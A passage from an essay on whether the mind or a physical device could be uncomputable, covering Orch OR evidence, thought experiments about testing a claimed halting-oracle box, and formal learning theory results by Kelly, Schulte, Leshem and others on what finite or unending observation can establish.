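Orch OR combines three claims: that the brain uses quantum effects, that collapse is a real physical event, and that collapse is uncomputable. Discussions of the theory often treat evidence for any of these claims as evidence that the mind is uncomputable, but either of the first two could be true without the third.

The brain certainly responds to quantum events in a weak sense, because a cell in the retina can react to a single photon. Whether neurons use lasting superpositions is much more doubtful. Besides microtubules, one candidate is the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that these could store quantum information in the brain, shielded inside clusters of calcium and phosphate. If so, a form of calcium whose nucleus is magnetic should affect the brain differently from ordinary calcium. In 2020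 researchers tested both forms on anaesthetised mice and found no significant difference. Even if Fisher were right, the brain would be a kind of quantum computer, and quantum computers cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

| Evidence | The brain uses quantum effects | Collapse is a real event | Collapse is uncomputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground detectors | No bearing | Against some versions of Diósi's equation | No bearing |
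| Anaesthesia in rats and mice | Slight support | No bearing | No bearing |
| Light from microtubules | Support for effects in microtubules outside the brain | No bearing | No bearing |
| Calcium in mice | Against Fisher's proposal | No bearing | No bearing |

Detecting the predicted radiation underground would not have supported Penrose's case against computers either. In Diósi's equation, collapse is random, and its probabilities are computable if the equation's constants are. The radiation would have been evidence for a theory of collapse that a Turing machine with random coin flips could simulate.

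No experiment so far provides evidence about whether collapse is uncomputable, because nobody has proposed an uncomputable law for it. Penrose gives two reasons to expect such a law. One is Geroch and Hartle's argument that quantum gravity might require solving an uncomputable problem, which shows at most that an uncomputable law is possible. The other is his own argument from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is uncomputable. His case for uncomputable collapse in the brain therefore still depends on that claim about understanding, and the existing experiments cannot independently support it.

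If someone proposed such a law, it would have to change the probabilities of quantum outcomes in the brain, at least when the brain poses a suitable question. Outcomes that always followed the usual probabilities would be no more useful to a thinker than coin tosses. Nobody has said what the changed probabilities would be or which outcomes physicists should examine.

### Gödel on nerve cells

The logician Hao Wang, who discussed philosophy with Gödel at length, reported in 1974 that Gödel thought the brain very likely works basically like a digital computer. Gödel also thought it practically certain that the observable consequences of physical laws have a finite limit of precision, which would rule out Siegelmann's networks as models of the brain. But he considered the view that no mind exists apart from matter a prejudice, and he expected science to refute it, perhaps by showing that the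 brain has too few nerve cells to do everything we can observe the mind doing.

Memory gives a rough example of how to look for such a shortage. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and if each stores a few bits, together they can hold several hundred trillion. The eyes send the brain very roughly ten million bits a second, or about 10¹⁶ over eighty years of waking life. Someone who could recall every moment of a long life in full visual detail, as confirmed by tests on randomly chosen moments, would remember far more than the synapses could store. No one has shown anything like this ability. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain only about a billion bits in a lifetime, so on this measure the brain has far more capacity than it needs.

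Even a real shortage of storage in the synapses would not show that thought is uncomputable, since a Turing machine's tape has room for any finite memory. It would count against theories on which synapses store all memories. Scientists would then look for other storage inside the cells before concluding that the mind was separate from matter, and microtubules would be an obvious candidate. If each of a neuron's billion tubulins could switch ten million times a second, as Hameroff and Penrose suggest, a single neuron could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second without any quantum effects. A mind that used this capacity could do more than it could if neurons were simple switches, but an ordinary computer could still simulate it.

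## What a finite test could show

Nobody can yet say how an uncomputable process would work in a brain, so one might instead test for its results by looking for a person or device that answers questions no computer can answer, and checking the answers. Several sceptics think such a test could never succeed, because people can only check finitely many answers.

### Every record fits a table

Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, imagines the unveiling of the world's first hypercomputer. It prints an endless sequence of whole numbers, which its engineers guarantee is uncomputable. However long the audience stays, it will see only finitely many numbers, and every finite sequence begins infinitely many computable sequences as well as uncomputable ones. For example, a program could store the numbers printed so far and follow them with zeros.

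A person's behaviour over a lifetime is also computable by the standard definition, whatever goes on in the brain. If the eyes send the brain about 10¹⁶ bits in eighty years, the number of different streams they could send is enormous but finite. A finite table could therefore list what a person would do in response to each stream, and including the other senses would only make the table longer. No physical object could hold the table, but a Turing machine has unlimited memory.

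The computability thesis is trivially true if it is only about what people actually do in their lives. It can be false only if it is about what people could do with unlimited time and memory, as Gödel's and Penrose's arguments are, or about the laws that govern the brain. Both kinds of claim go beyond any record of behaviour.

Deutsch saw the same difficulty for physical systems in 1985. There are infinitely many programs, so no experiment could show directly that none of them simulates a given system. He still considered the question scientific, and compared it to the third law of thermodynamics, under which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No thermometer could refute the law, because a reading of limited accuracy cannot distinguish absolute zero from a temperature slightly above it. But a theory that had passed its own tests could contradict the law, so Deutsch counts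 it as empirical.

The argument from finite records also applies to ordinary machines. An adding machine that accepts eight-digit numbers can add only about 10¹⁶ pairs, so a finite table could list all of its behaviour too. The philosopher Saul Kripke discussed a sceptic who asks how we know that someone is adding, rather than following a rule that matches addition up to some large number and gives 5 after that. No finite list of sums can rule out every such rule.

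In early 2004, contributors to an email list on the foundations of mathematics argued about whether we could verify a hypercomputer when we can check only finitely many of its outputs. Chow (2004), in a message about Davis's article *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, mostly agreed with Davis but worried that the same argument would prove that nobody can know that a computer multiplies. Ord (2004) accepted that verifying a hypercomputer is a serious problem, but denied that the finite number of outputs is the cause, since otherwise we should also doubt that ordinary computers are possible. He thought the problem is that nobody can trace a hypercomputer's steps by hand.

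I think Ord is right about this.

Anyone who doubts a machine's arithmetic can redo it on paper, however few calculations the machine has done. Chow similarly concluded that what matters is whether people can confirm an answer by a finite check. They can confirm that 34 × 27 is 918, but no finite check of the same kind can confirm that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent.

### A box that answers halting questions

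In *Crystal Ball Theory*, Friedman (2004) imagines that aliens have left a crystal ball in the Nevada desert, with a keyboard attached. A lead shield surrounds it, and anyone who breaks the shield will destroy what is inside. The user types in a program of at most 100 instructions, and within moments a screen displays HALTS or DOES NOT HALT. The aliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers. A person who could answer such questions at a glance, without knowing how, would raise the same problems for testers, as long as nobody could look inside the person's head.

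Friedman and Ord would begin with questions that mathematicians have already answered with great effort, such as whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem ever halts. Suppose the testers ask a hundred such questions, half with each answer, and the box gets them all right. The chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so the testers can rule out luck, but it is harder to rule out that the box is an ordinary computer.

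| What might be in the box | How testers could expose it |
|---|---|
| A device that guesses | Ask a hundred questions with mixed answers |
| A computer that runs each program for a minute, then displays DOES NOT HALT | Ask about a program that provably halts, but much later |
| A computer with a stored list of known theorems | Ask questions that mathematicians settle only after the box is sealed |
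| A computer that searches for proofs from stronger axioms than the testers use | No general way |

Chow added to Friedman's story a second group of aliens, who warn that the makers of the ball are charlatans. According to the warning, the makers have followed human mathematics closely, worked out which answers people can check, and stored those answers in the ball. Ord thought testers could find good reasons to dismiss such a suspicion. One way to find them would be to wait. In 2004 nobody had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, so nobody could have checked the box's answer about a program that searches for a counterexample. Harald Helfgott proved it in 2013, so we now know this program never halts. If a box sealed in 2004 had been right about many questions that people settled later, including some conjectures that turned out to be false, its makers could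 not simply have copied human theorems.

A finite test would still not rule out a computer that is better at mathematics than the testers. Because the halting problem is uncomputable, the computer must fail on some halting questions, but the testers can expose it only if they know the right answer to one of them. If they adopt stronger axioms, they may expose this computer but not one whose axioms are stronger still.

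If the testers had the text of a particular rival program, they could tell it apart from a real halting oracle with one question. As in the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable, they would build a program that halts if the rival predicts that it will not, and otherwise runs forever. They would then ask whether this program halts, which a real oracle would answer correctly and the rival would not. But as Deutsch pointed out, infinitely many other rivals would remain. Each such question also has to contain the whole rival program, so a box that accepts only 100 instructions could not be tested this way against much larger rivals.

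The box's size and speed provide better evidence. If its programs use two symbols and fifty states, there are about 10²³⁰ of them, too many for a table in a crystal ball to hold an answer for each. A computer could instead use Ord's hint, the number of these programs that halt, which has fewer than 800 binary digits. But it would have to wait for the slowest halting program to stop, which would take unimaginably long. Taranovsky (2004), in *Re: On Hypercomputation*, makes a similar point about knowing which program runs longest, and thinks that an efficient imitation would probably need a table that grows exponentially with the size of the programs. So neither a table nor a hint could explain a small, fast box that was right about every program it accepts. But testers can check only some of its answers, so they cannot establish that it is right about every program.

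### Which errors people can detect

| Screen displays | What the program does | How testers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| HALTS | Halts | Run it until it stops |
| HALTS | Runs forever | Only by proving that it runs forever |
| DOES NOT HALT | Halts | Run it until it stops |
| DOES NOT HALT | Runs forever | Only by proving that it runs forever |

In principle, the testers can detect every false DOES NOT HALT by running the program until it stops, though they may not live long enough to see it. They have no general method for detecting a false HALTS. For example, the 745-state machine from the section on mathematical insight halts only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent and the screen displays HALTS, the answer is wrong, but nobody can prove this from those axioms.

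Vorobey (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, argued that a box claimed to solve the halting problem is for all practical purposes indistinguishable from a very clever program whose method nobody knows, and that the claim is unfalsifiable. But the claim is falsifiable, because a single false DOES NOT HALT would refute it. Deutsch had already described how an ordinary computer could reveal such an error by listing programs as they halt, if one that the box had classified as running forever appeared on the list.

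### Asking for the number of steps

Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposed a way to make the other kind of error detectable too. Instead of displaying HALTS, the box would have to display a number of steps within which the program will stop. If the program is still running after that many steps, the answer was wrong. A finite test could then expose any wrong answer, although no computer could give the right answer every time. Taylor concluded that the hypothesis that a box is a hypercomputer can meet the philosopher Karl Popper's standard for a scientific hypothesis, which is that some possible observation could refute it.

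Vanessa Kosoy, another contributor, replied that people can take in only a limited amount of information at once, so the number has to arrive digit by digit, and it may never end. If the testers ask about the 745-state machine and the screen displays digits for a year, they know only that the number is very long. They should expect that if the machine halts at all, since busy beaver numbers are so large. They could require the box to display the number of digits first, but that count might never end either.

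A box could mislead people in this way without ever contradicting itself. Nonstandard models satisfy all the axioms of Peano arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, a program that really runs forever counts as halting after one of the extra numbers of steps, and that number has infinitely many digits. Kosoy pointed out that people could not tell a box that followed such a model from a real halting oracle unless they assumed axioms beyond Peano arithmetic.

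Taylor accepted the objection and, in *On the falsifiability of hypercomputation, part 2*, looked for an uncomputable ability that people could test with single-digit answers. The box is given a program that prints either 0 or 1 if it halts. It must display the digit that the program would print, and if the program never halts, either digit will do. Taylor calls a device that always does this an arbitration oracle. Testers can detect every error by running the program until it prints the other digit. No computer could always do this, because one could write a program that finds out what the computer predicts for it and prints the opposite digit.

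This ability is weaker than solving the halting problem, and Taylor argues that nothing stronger is testable in this sense. An arbitration oracle can go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and decide whether to accept each, without ever contradicting Peano arithmetic or its own earlier decisions:

1. For each sentence, write a program that searches for a proof or a disproof from the axioms and the sentences accepted so far. It prints 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof.
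2. Ask the oracle about this program, and accept the sentence if the answer is 1 or its negation if the answer is 0.
3. If there is a proof or a disproof, the oracle must agree with it. If there is neither, both choices are consistent.

The same procedure can include sentences about a halting oracle. The device can then give answers to halting questions that nobody reasoning from Peano arithmetic could ever refute, even though some of the answers may be false.

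By Popper's standard, at least, Taylor's result answers the charge that uncomputable abilities can never be tested. But after any number of correct answers, the box might still be either an arbitration oracle or a computer that has not yet made a mistake. It is a further question whether testers who went on forever would eventually settle on the truth.

### Asking for proofs

Testers could also ask the box to justify its answers. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, studied how far this could go. They treat a box simply as a collection of inputs, outputs and answering times, and they proved that no computable rule limits how long the justifications must be. Applied to the halting problem, the proof runs as follows:

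1. Take a formal system that proves "this program halts" for every program that halts and for no others.
2. Suppose a computable rule gives, for programs of each length, a maximum length for the shortest proof.
3. There are only finitely many proofs up to that length, so a computer could check them all.
4. If one of them proves that the program halts, it halts. If none does, it never will.
5. This method would solve the halting problem, so there is no such rule.

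A correct answer of HALTS may therefore need a proof far too long for anyone to read. A correct answer of DOES NOT HALT may have no proof in the testers' system, because no consistent formal system proves every true claim of this kind. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that no computable system of proof could justify all of a box's answers.

They suggest a more modest test. Testers prepare a set of questions with known answers of both kinds, preferably with proofs. A wrong answer refutes the claim, unless the box is allowed to make occasional errors. If all the answers are right, the testers can compare the answering times with the difficulty of the proofs. A program that searches for proofs should usually take longer when the proofs are harder, so equal times would suggest that the box works differently. A computer with stored answers would also take equal times, so this test is most useful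 with questions that the box's makers could not have anticipated.

The researchers point out that it is hard to verify even that a box solves a computable problem unusually fast. Claims about speed in computer science usually concern how the running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, but testers can time only finitely many lengths. No finite set of timings will settle such a claim unless the testers already know something about the rate of growth.

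### What testers can check by asking questions

Sometimes people can check an answer that they could not have worked out for themselves, by questioning the box about it. Leitsch and colleagues give an example about networks of points joined by lines. Two networks have the same form if one can relabel the points of one to get the other. If the box's answer is that two large networks have the same form, it can display the relabelling. If its answer is that they differ, the testers can do the following:

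1. Secretly toss a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. Shuffle its labels and show the result to the box.
3. Ask which of the two networks it came from.
4. Repeat this many times.

If the networks differ in form, a powerful enough box can always tell which one was shuffled. If they have the same form, the shuffled network could have come from either, so the box can only guess. It would guess correctly in all twenty rounds about once in a million attempts. The testers never have to compare the networks themselves.

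In an interactive proof, testers check a black box's answers by asking it further questions, which they choose with the help of coin tosses. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. Taranovsky (2012), in *Testing Hypercomputers*, notes that without coin tosses the testers can check only answers that come with a short written proof. With coins and two boxes that cannot communicate, they can check a wider range of problems than with one box, because they can compare the boxes' answers, like a detective who questions two suspects in separate rooms.

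Chow accepted that testers could use methods of this kind to expose an impostor with very little work when the question is whether a program halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. But this question is computable, and Chow saw no way to extend the methods to the claim that a program never halts. The testers' limit would therefore be much higher but still finite.

A 2020 theorem by Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues partly changes this. It shows that two separated boxes sharing entangled particles could convince testers that a program halts, however long it takes, by answering a few short questions. If the program never halts, the boxes will probably fail the test. Assuming that quantum mechanics is right and the boxes are separate, testers could detect a false HALTS without running the program or waiting for endless digits. But no computable function of the program's length limits how much entanglement the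 boxes would need to pass when the program does halt. There is still no such test for the claim that a program runs forever.

### Evidence from how the box works

Goldbach's conjecture, which was unresolved in 2004, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Davis thought that a program of about 100 instructions could search for a counterexample. He asked whether anyone would accept it as a proof of the conjecture if the aliens' machine displayed DOES NOT HALT for this program. But if the aliens explained how their machine works, he wrote, "it would be another matter."

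Deutsch thinks we trust ordinary calculators for the same reason. Checking one calculator against another only moves the question to the second machine. We are confident because we accept the empirical physical theory that the designers used. Similarly, Ord asks us to imagine a machine whose answers the best computers have checked for a thousand years without finding an error. Physical theory has not changed in that time, and it explains how the machine works. It would be strange to reject the machine's answers only because nobody can check each one.

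Chow replied that such evidence can never equal a direct check. Suppose the machine's answer is that a search for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory never halts. Someone who believes the axioms are contradictory can say the answer refutes the physics, and no experiment could decide between that person and the physicists. Chow still allowed for weaker "silver standards" of evidence.

Physicists regularly rely on evidence of this weaker kind, and Taranovsky gave an example of how it could work. Suppose the axioms have a 90 per cent chance of being consistent and the theory behind the machine has an 89 per cent chance of being true. If the theory is true, the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise half of the time. If the machine then answers that the search for a contradiction never halts, the probability that the axioms are consistent rises to 99.2 per cent and the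 probability that the theory is true rises to 93.5 per cent.

The second increase depends on the assumption that a faulty machine guesses. If a faulty machine always answered DOES NOT HALT for a program it had not seen stop, the same answer would slightly lower the probability of the theory, to about 88 per cent. The probability of consistency would still rise to nearly 99 per cent, because the theory was already likely to be true. So an answer supports the theory only if a faulty machine would probably have given a different one. The early tests should therefore use questions that a computer would probably fail.

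Critics then ask how the theory could become well established. Kurur (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, imagines a theory which predicts that the digits of some constant of nature encode the halting problem. Physicists cannot calculate all the predicted digits, but they can calculate some by finding which short programs halt, and partly check the theory by comparing these digits with measurements. The theory would also make ordinary predictions. Deutsch adds that its uncomputable predictions would have to be so closely connected with the rest that nobody could remove them and keep the other successes.

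Chow makes a better objection, that every proposed hypercomputer relies on a physical theory being exactly right to infinite precision, energy or time. Ordinary predictions do not need this, and past physical theories have broken down when physicists extended them too far. This counts strongly against the black-hole computer and Siegelmann's networks, but it would not apply to a theory whose uncomputable effects appeared at ordinary scales.

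Taranovsky suggests that such a theory might make many seemingly unrelated predictions that experiments confirm, and that its answers to mathematical questions might fit together and agree with proofs found later. Someone could still insist that nature is computable and only matches an uncomputable process in the cases checked so far. Taranovsky compares this with the idea that the world began in 9999 BC, already looking older. No observation can refute that idea, but nobody takes it as a reason to doubt ancient history.

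For a person, examining the mechanism would mean studying the brain. A hundred correct answers to halting questions would be astonishing, but unless scientists knew how the person did it, they would reasonably suspect a trick or an exceptional but computable talent for mathematics. The same answers would be much stronger evidence if an independently tested law implied that neurons could produce them. An independently tested law could also refute the computability thesis without any such answers, if it implied that ordinary thought depends on probabilities that no program can calculate.

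## What unending observation could show

No finite test can rule out that a person or device is an ordinary computer, because some look-up table fits any finite record. Someone who went on asking questions forever would still have only a finite record on any given day, but over time they might arrive at the right opinion and keep it, without ever being certain of it. Logicians have worked out which hypotheses an inquirer can settle in this way. If a person's behaviour is computable, an inquirer with the right method will eventually settle on that opinion, but if it is not, no method is guaranteed to settle on the opinion that it is uncomputable.

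### Settling on the truth without being certain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives the example of an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to learn whether all ravens are black. A cautious ornithologist never asserts more than the evidence guarantees, and so never asserts that they all are. A bolder one asserts it after the first black raven and gives it up only if a raven of another colour appears. The bold ornithologist is right from the start if all ravens are black, and otherwise from the day the first exception appears. But nothing announces the moment when an inquirer reaches the truth, which William James expressed by saying that no bell tolls. If all ravens are black, the bold ornithologist can never be sure of it.

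In 1965 Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold made this idea exact. An inquirer receives an endless series of observations and, after each one, judges a hypothesis true or false. The inquirer decides the hypothesis in the limit if, whatever the observations are, the judgments eventually settle on the correct answer.

Some hypotheses allow only half of this. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, discuss the hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. Suppose physicists report each year whether they have discovered a new kind. No finite series of reports could prove or disprove the hypothesis, because any discovery might or might not be the last. But an inquirer could say "false" in each year with a discovery and "true" in each year without one. The inquirer would then settle on "true" if the discoveries eventually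 stop, and keep returning to "false" if they never do. The hypothesis is therefore verifiable in the limit, meaning that some method settles on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis is refutable in the limit if some method settles on "false" exactly when it is false.

The particle hypothesis is not refutable in the limit. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, prove this for a hypothesis of the same form by imagining an adversary who withholds new particles while the inquirer says "false" and supplies one whenever the inquirer says "true". If the inquirer settles on "false", the discoveries stop, so the hypothesis is true and the inquirer is wrong. If the inquirer never stops returning to "true", the discoveries never stop, so the hypothesis is false and the inquirer has failed to settle on "false". Every method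 is therefore defeated by some possible series of observations. A reliable method has to succeed on every possible series, so the proof doesn't require nature to behave like the adversary.

### Whether a person's behaviour is computable

In *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly (1990) apply this approach to Penrose, who wrote *The Emperor's New Mind*. They number all the possible inputs and outputs, so that his behaviour becomes a function on the whole numbers. They report a proof that no scientist, not even one with uncomputable powers, can decide in the limit whether such a function is computable. From this they conclude that observation cannot settle the question and that it is therefore metaphysical in Kant's sense.

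The theorem excludes any method that ends up right in both cases. As with the particles, though, one half is possible. An inquirer can verify in the limit that someone's behaviour is computable:

1. Put all the computable functions in a list.
2. After each answer, find the first function on the list that agrees with every answer so far.
3. Say "not computable" if this is a different function from last time, and "computable" if it is the same.

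If the behaviour is computable, the right function is somewhere on the list. Observation eventually rules out every wrong function before it, and from then on the inquirer always says "computable". If the behaviour is uncomputable, every function on the list eventually fails, so the inquirer says "not computable" infinitely often and never settles on "computable".

Nobody can refute the hypothesis in the limit, however. Suppose an inquirer claims to settle on "not computable" exactly when the behaviour is uncomputable. An adversary who plays the part of the person can answer as follows:

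1. While the inquirer says "not computable", answer 0 to every question.
2. Whenever the inquirer says "computable", take the next function on the list and give an answer that differs from that function's answer to the same question.

If the inquirer settles on "not computable", the answers are all 0 from some point on, so they are computable and the inquirer is wrong. If the inquirer keeps returning to "computable", the adversary eventually contradicts every function on the list, so the behaviour is uncomputable but the inquirer never settles on that verdict.

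No one could reliably tell from a mind's behaviour that it was uncomputable, even by observing it forever. An inquirer could at most see each computable explanation fail in turn, and would see the same thing for a very long time if the mind were computable but its program came late in the list of candidates.

### Why the inquirer must not be a computer

The verification method requires a list that no program can print. A program can list all programs, but some of these never return an answer to certain questions, and no general method can identify which ones. An inquirer testing a program that has not yet answered therefore risks either waiting forever or discarding a program that is only slow.

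No cleverer method avoids the problem. Suppose a program V verified in the limit that behaviour is computable. A second program could then defeat it:

1. Any finite series of answers could continue in an uncomputable way. On such a continuation V must not settle on "computable", so sooner or later it prints "not computable".
2. The second program therefore tries out one continuation after another, running a copy of V on each, until it finds one that makes V print "not computable". This search always succeeds.
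3. It gives those answers and then searches again from where it has got to, and so on without end.

A program has produced all of these answers, so the behaviour is computable. Yet V prints "not computable" infinitely often, so it has failed.

If cognitive scientists are right that human thought is computable, then their own inquiries are computable too, and no computable inquiry can reliably settle on that conclusion from behaviour. Kelly calls this the empirical irony of cognitive science. A scientist with a halting oracle, whose own thought would not be computable, could reach the conclusion reliably, because the oracle would identify the programs that never answer.

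The irony depends on the scientist starting with no information about the mind under study. If the scientist knew a computable bound on how long the person's program took to answer each question, an ordinary computer could verify the hypothesis in the limit, by the same process of elimination that Alice and Bob use in the argument about Bell correlations. Physics might provide such a bound, but only if the brain follows computable laws, and a scientist who already knew that would have little need to study behaviour.

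A more specific hypothesis is also easier to test. Suppose that the person's behaviour comes from a finite automaton with at most some very large number of states. There are only finitely many automata of that size, and all of them answer every question, so a computer could in principle run them all and refute the hypothesis with certainty if it were false. If the hypothesis sets no maximum size, a computer can still verify it in the limit by going through larger and larger automata. Many computationalists may believe that actual people are finite automata, since every real computer has limited memory and probably every brain does too. The irony applies to the general computability thesis, which covers what people could do with unlimited memory.

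Glymour and Kelly's conclusion that the question is metaphysical therefore goes too far. Their theorem assumes an observer who sees only behaviour and has to allow for every possible function. It doesn't apply to a neuroscientist who examines the mechanism, or to a physicist whose well-tested theory already excludes most of those functions.

### A box that prints one particular sequence

A more definite claim might seem easier to test. Suppose a box prints an endless series of 0s and 1s, and its makers claim that the nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. The inquirer now has to compare the output with one sequence instead of considering every computable function. An inquirer with a halting oracle could detect any error as soon as it was printed, but what could an inquirer with only a computer do?

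According to Kelly and Schulte, a computer can refute this claim in the limit but cannot verify it in the limit. One way to refute it is as follows:

1. Run every program for which the box has printed 0. If one of them halts, print "false" from then on.
2. Keep a queue of the programs for which the box has printed 1, and run those as well. Each time the program at the front of the queue halts, remove it and print "true" once.
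3. At all other times, print "false".

If the box has wrongly printed 0 for a program, the computer eventually detects the error. If it has wrongly printed 1, that program reaches the front of the queue and stays there, so the computer never prints "true" again. In both cases the computer eventually prints only "false". If the box is genuine, every program in the queue eventually halts, and the computer prints "true" infinitely often, though it also prints "false" again and again.

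Kelly and Schulte found that the same standard covers far more powerful boxes. Suppose a box gives the verdict "true" or "false" on every sentence of arithmetic. A halting oracle could not do that, and neither could an oracle for the halting problem of machines with halting oracles, or any later oracle in this series. But a computer can check simple sums directly and check the box's other verdicts against one another. If the verdict is that some number has a certain property, the computer waits for the box to confirm this for a particular number. If the verdict is that no number has the property, a single example confirmed by the box shows that it has made an error. With a queue like the one above, the computer's own answer settles on "false" exactly when at least one of the box's verdicts is wrong.

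### Leshem's theorem

In *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, Leshem considers a black box that is supposed to print a particular uncomputable sequence S of 0s and 1s. Leshem proves that no computable procedure eventually accepts the box for good if it prints S and eventually rejects it for good if it prints anything else.

The proof starts with a program that supposedly does this, and uses it to compute S:

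1. If the box prints S, the program accepts it every time from some point on. Say this is from the 100th digit.
2. Consider all the finite sequences that the program would accept at every length from 100 digits up to their full length. They form a tree, which branches wherever the program would accept both a 0 and a 1 as the next digit.
3. An endless branch of this tree is a sequence that the program would go on accepting forever. Only S is like that, so the tree has exactly one endless branch and all the others end after finitely many digits.
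4. To find any digit of S, a computer can grow the tree, one level at a time, until all the surviving sequences agree on that digit.

Step 4 always succeeds. If sequences with the wrong digit survived at every level, they would form an infinite tree of their own. An infinite tree with at most two branches at each point must contain an endless branch, and that branch would not be S. So S is computable, which contradicts the assumption that it is uncomputable.

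Leshem's version of step 2 has a gap. It includes every sequence that the program accepts even once, and the program might briefly accept a different dead end at every length. Kelly and Schulte had already given a sound version of the argument, which proves more than Leshem's theorem because it assumes only that the program settles on acceptance exactly when the box prints S. So no computer can even verify in the limit that a box prints a given uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s.

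Leshem overstates the case in concluding that anyone who accepts a theory on which the physical Church–Turing thesis is false must revise Popper's account of how experiments refute theories. For the halting sequence, a computer can still permanently reject every incorrect sequence, and physicists could test the theory's ordinary predictions in the usual way. The theorem also assumes that the testers have only computers. If the theory were true, they could build a second box and compare the two, though a fault in the theory might affect both.

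Leshem also proved a positive result about measurements with random error. Suppose physicists repeatedly measure a quantity whose true value is a whole number n. With probability one, a computer can settle in the limit whether program n halts. It rounds the average of the measurements so far to the nearest whole number, runs the program with that number, and prints "does not halt" unless the program has stopped. Eventually the average stays close to n, and from then on the computer changes its answer at most once. This works for any single halting question, but an endless series of them is harder because it can require endless changes of answer.

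Measurements of this kind also bear on the version of the computability thesis that allows for chance and requires only that the brain's probabilities be computable. In 1973 the statistician Thomas Cover showed that someone who watches a coin forever can settle, with probability one, whether its bias is a rational number. The method can fail for certain irrational biases, but a bias chosen at random has probability zero of being one of them. It tests the rational numbers in order and accepts one only if the proportion of heads stays extremely close to it. An ideal inquirer could do the same with a list of all computable numbers, and so find out whether a neuron fires with a computable probability, though once again no program can print the list.

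### When one observation can be any whole number

Kelly and Schulte show that a computer can sometimes refute a theory with certainty even though no computer can work out its predictions. Suppose the theory is that a box displays, for each program in turn, the exact number of steps the program takes to halt, or 0 if it never halts. No computer can predict the display, but as in Taylor's proposal, a computer can eventually expose any error by running the programs.

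Their own example is much harder to predict, because no oracle in the series described above could work out its numbers. Each observation combines an answer with the evidence a computer needs to check it, as the number of steps does.

The proof of Leshem's theorem does not work here because the tree has infinitely many branches at each point. For a program that never halts, the box could wrongly display 1, or 2, or any other number. The computer would catch each error, but it would take longer for larger numbers. So there is no level of the tree at which all the wrong branches have ended, and the computer cannot find the right answer by elimination.

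The table applies to the claim that a box produces one particular sequence and gives Kelly and Schulte's results on how hard that sequence can be to predict.

| What some computer program can do | Each observation is 0 or 1 | Each observation is any whole number |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the claim with certainty if it is false | The sequence must be computable | The sequence can be uncomputable |
| Settle on the right verdict in the limit | The sequence must be computable | The sequence can be uncomputable |
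| Verify the claim in the limit | The sequence must be computable | The sequence can be uncomputable |
| Refute the claim in the limit | The sequence can be uncomputable | The sequence can be uncomputable |

The first column of results would be the same for any fixed number of possible observations, such as the ten digits or the letters of the alphabet. Human observers probably have a fixed number too, because they can distinguish only a limited number of things at a glance. As Kosoy objected to Taylor's proposal, a large number reaches us digit by digit, and we may never find out whether it ends. Kelly and Schulte ask whether any real scientific theory resembles their example, but they do not claim that one does.

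### Degrees of belief

Scientists rarely declare a hypothesis true or false. According to Bayesians, they should hold degrees of belief and update them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Computability matters for Bayesians too, although Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, calls it an "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept in scientific method.

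A Bayesian must give a hypothesis probability zero as soon as the observations contradict it. Suppose the box displays 0 for a program that will halt after a trillion steps. The display already contradicts the claim that the box is genuine, although nobody knows this yet. An ordinary computer can detect the error when the program halts, but a perfect Bayesian would have to detect it immediately, which requires answering a halting question. So no computable Bayesian can reliably approach certainty about this box, though a simple program can refute false claims about it. Kelly and Schulte proved that a Bayesian would fail on their harder example whichever oracle in the series it had.

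Kelly and Schulte mention a Bayesian reply. Every Bayesian can be certain, according to their own initial beliefs, of approaching the truth, because those beliefs give probability zero to the series of observations on which they would fail. Kelly and Schulte leave readers to judge whether this standard is too lenient or their own is too strict. The reply is weak if the initial beliefs give probability zero to something that might really happen, as the most famous proposal for ideal initial beliefs does.

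### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign probabilities to any series of observations before seeing any evidence. The observations are written as 0s and 1s, and a universal Turing machine runs on endless fair coin tosses in place of a program. The prior probability M(x) of a series x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Each program of ℓ digits comes up with probability 1/2^ℓ, so M(x) is the sum of 1/2^ℓ over all the programs whose output begins with x. Short programs count for most, so simple explanations start out more probable than complicated ones. After seeing x, the reasoner predicts the next digit by comparing M(x1) with M(x0).

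The prior is attractive because it competes well with every computable method of prediction. If a rival assigns probabilities using a program k binary digits long, M(x) is at least roughly 1/2^k times the probability the rival gives to x, however long x becomes. If k is 1,000 and there are a billion observations, the reasoner's disadvantage averages at most about a millionth of a binary digit per observation.

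No computer can calculate M, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print x. A reasoner with a halting oracle could calculate it. The ideal reasoner is therefore itself a hypercomputer.

### The aliens' halting oracle

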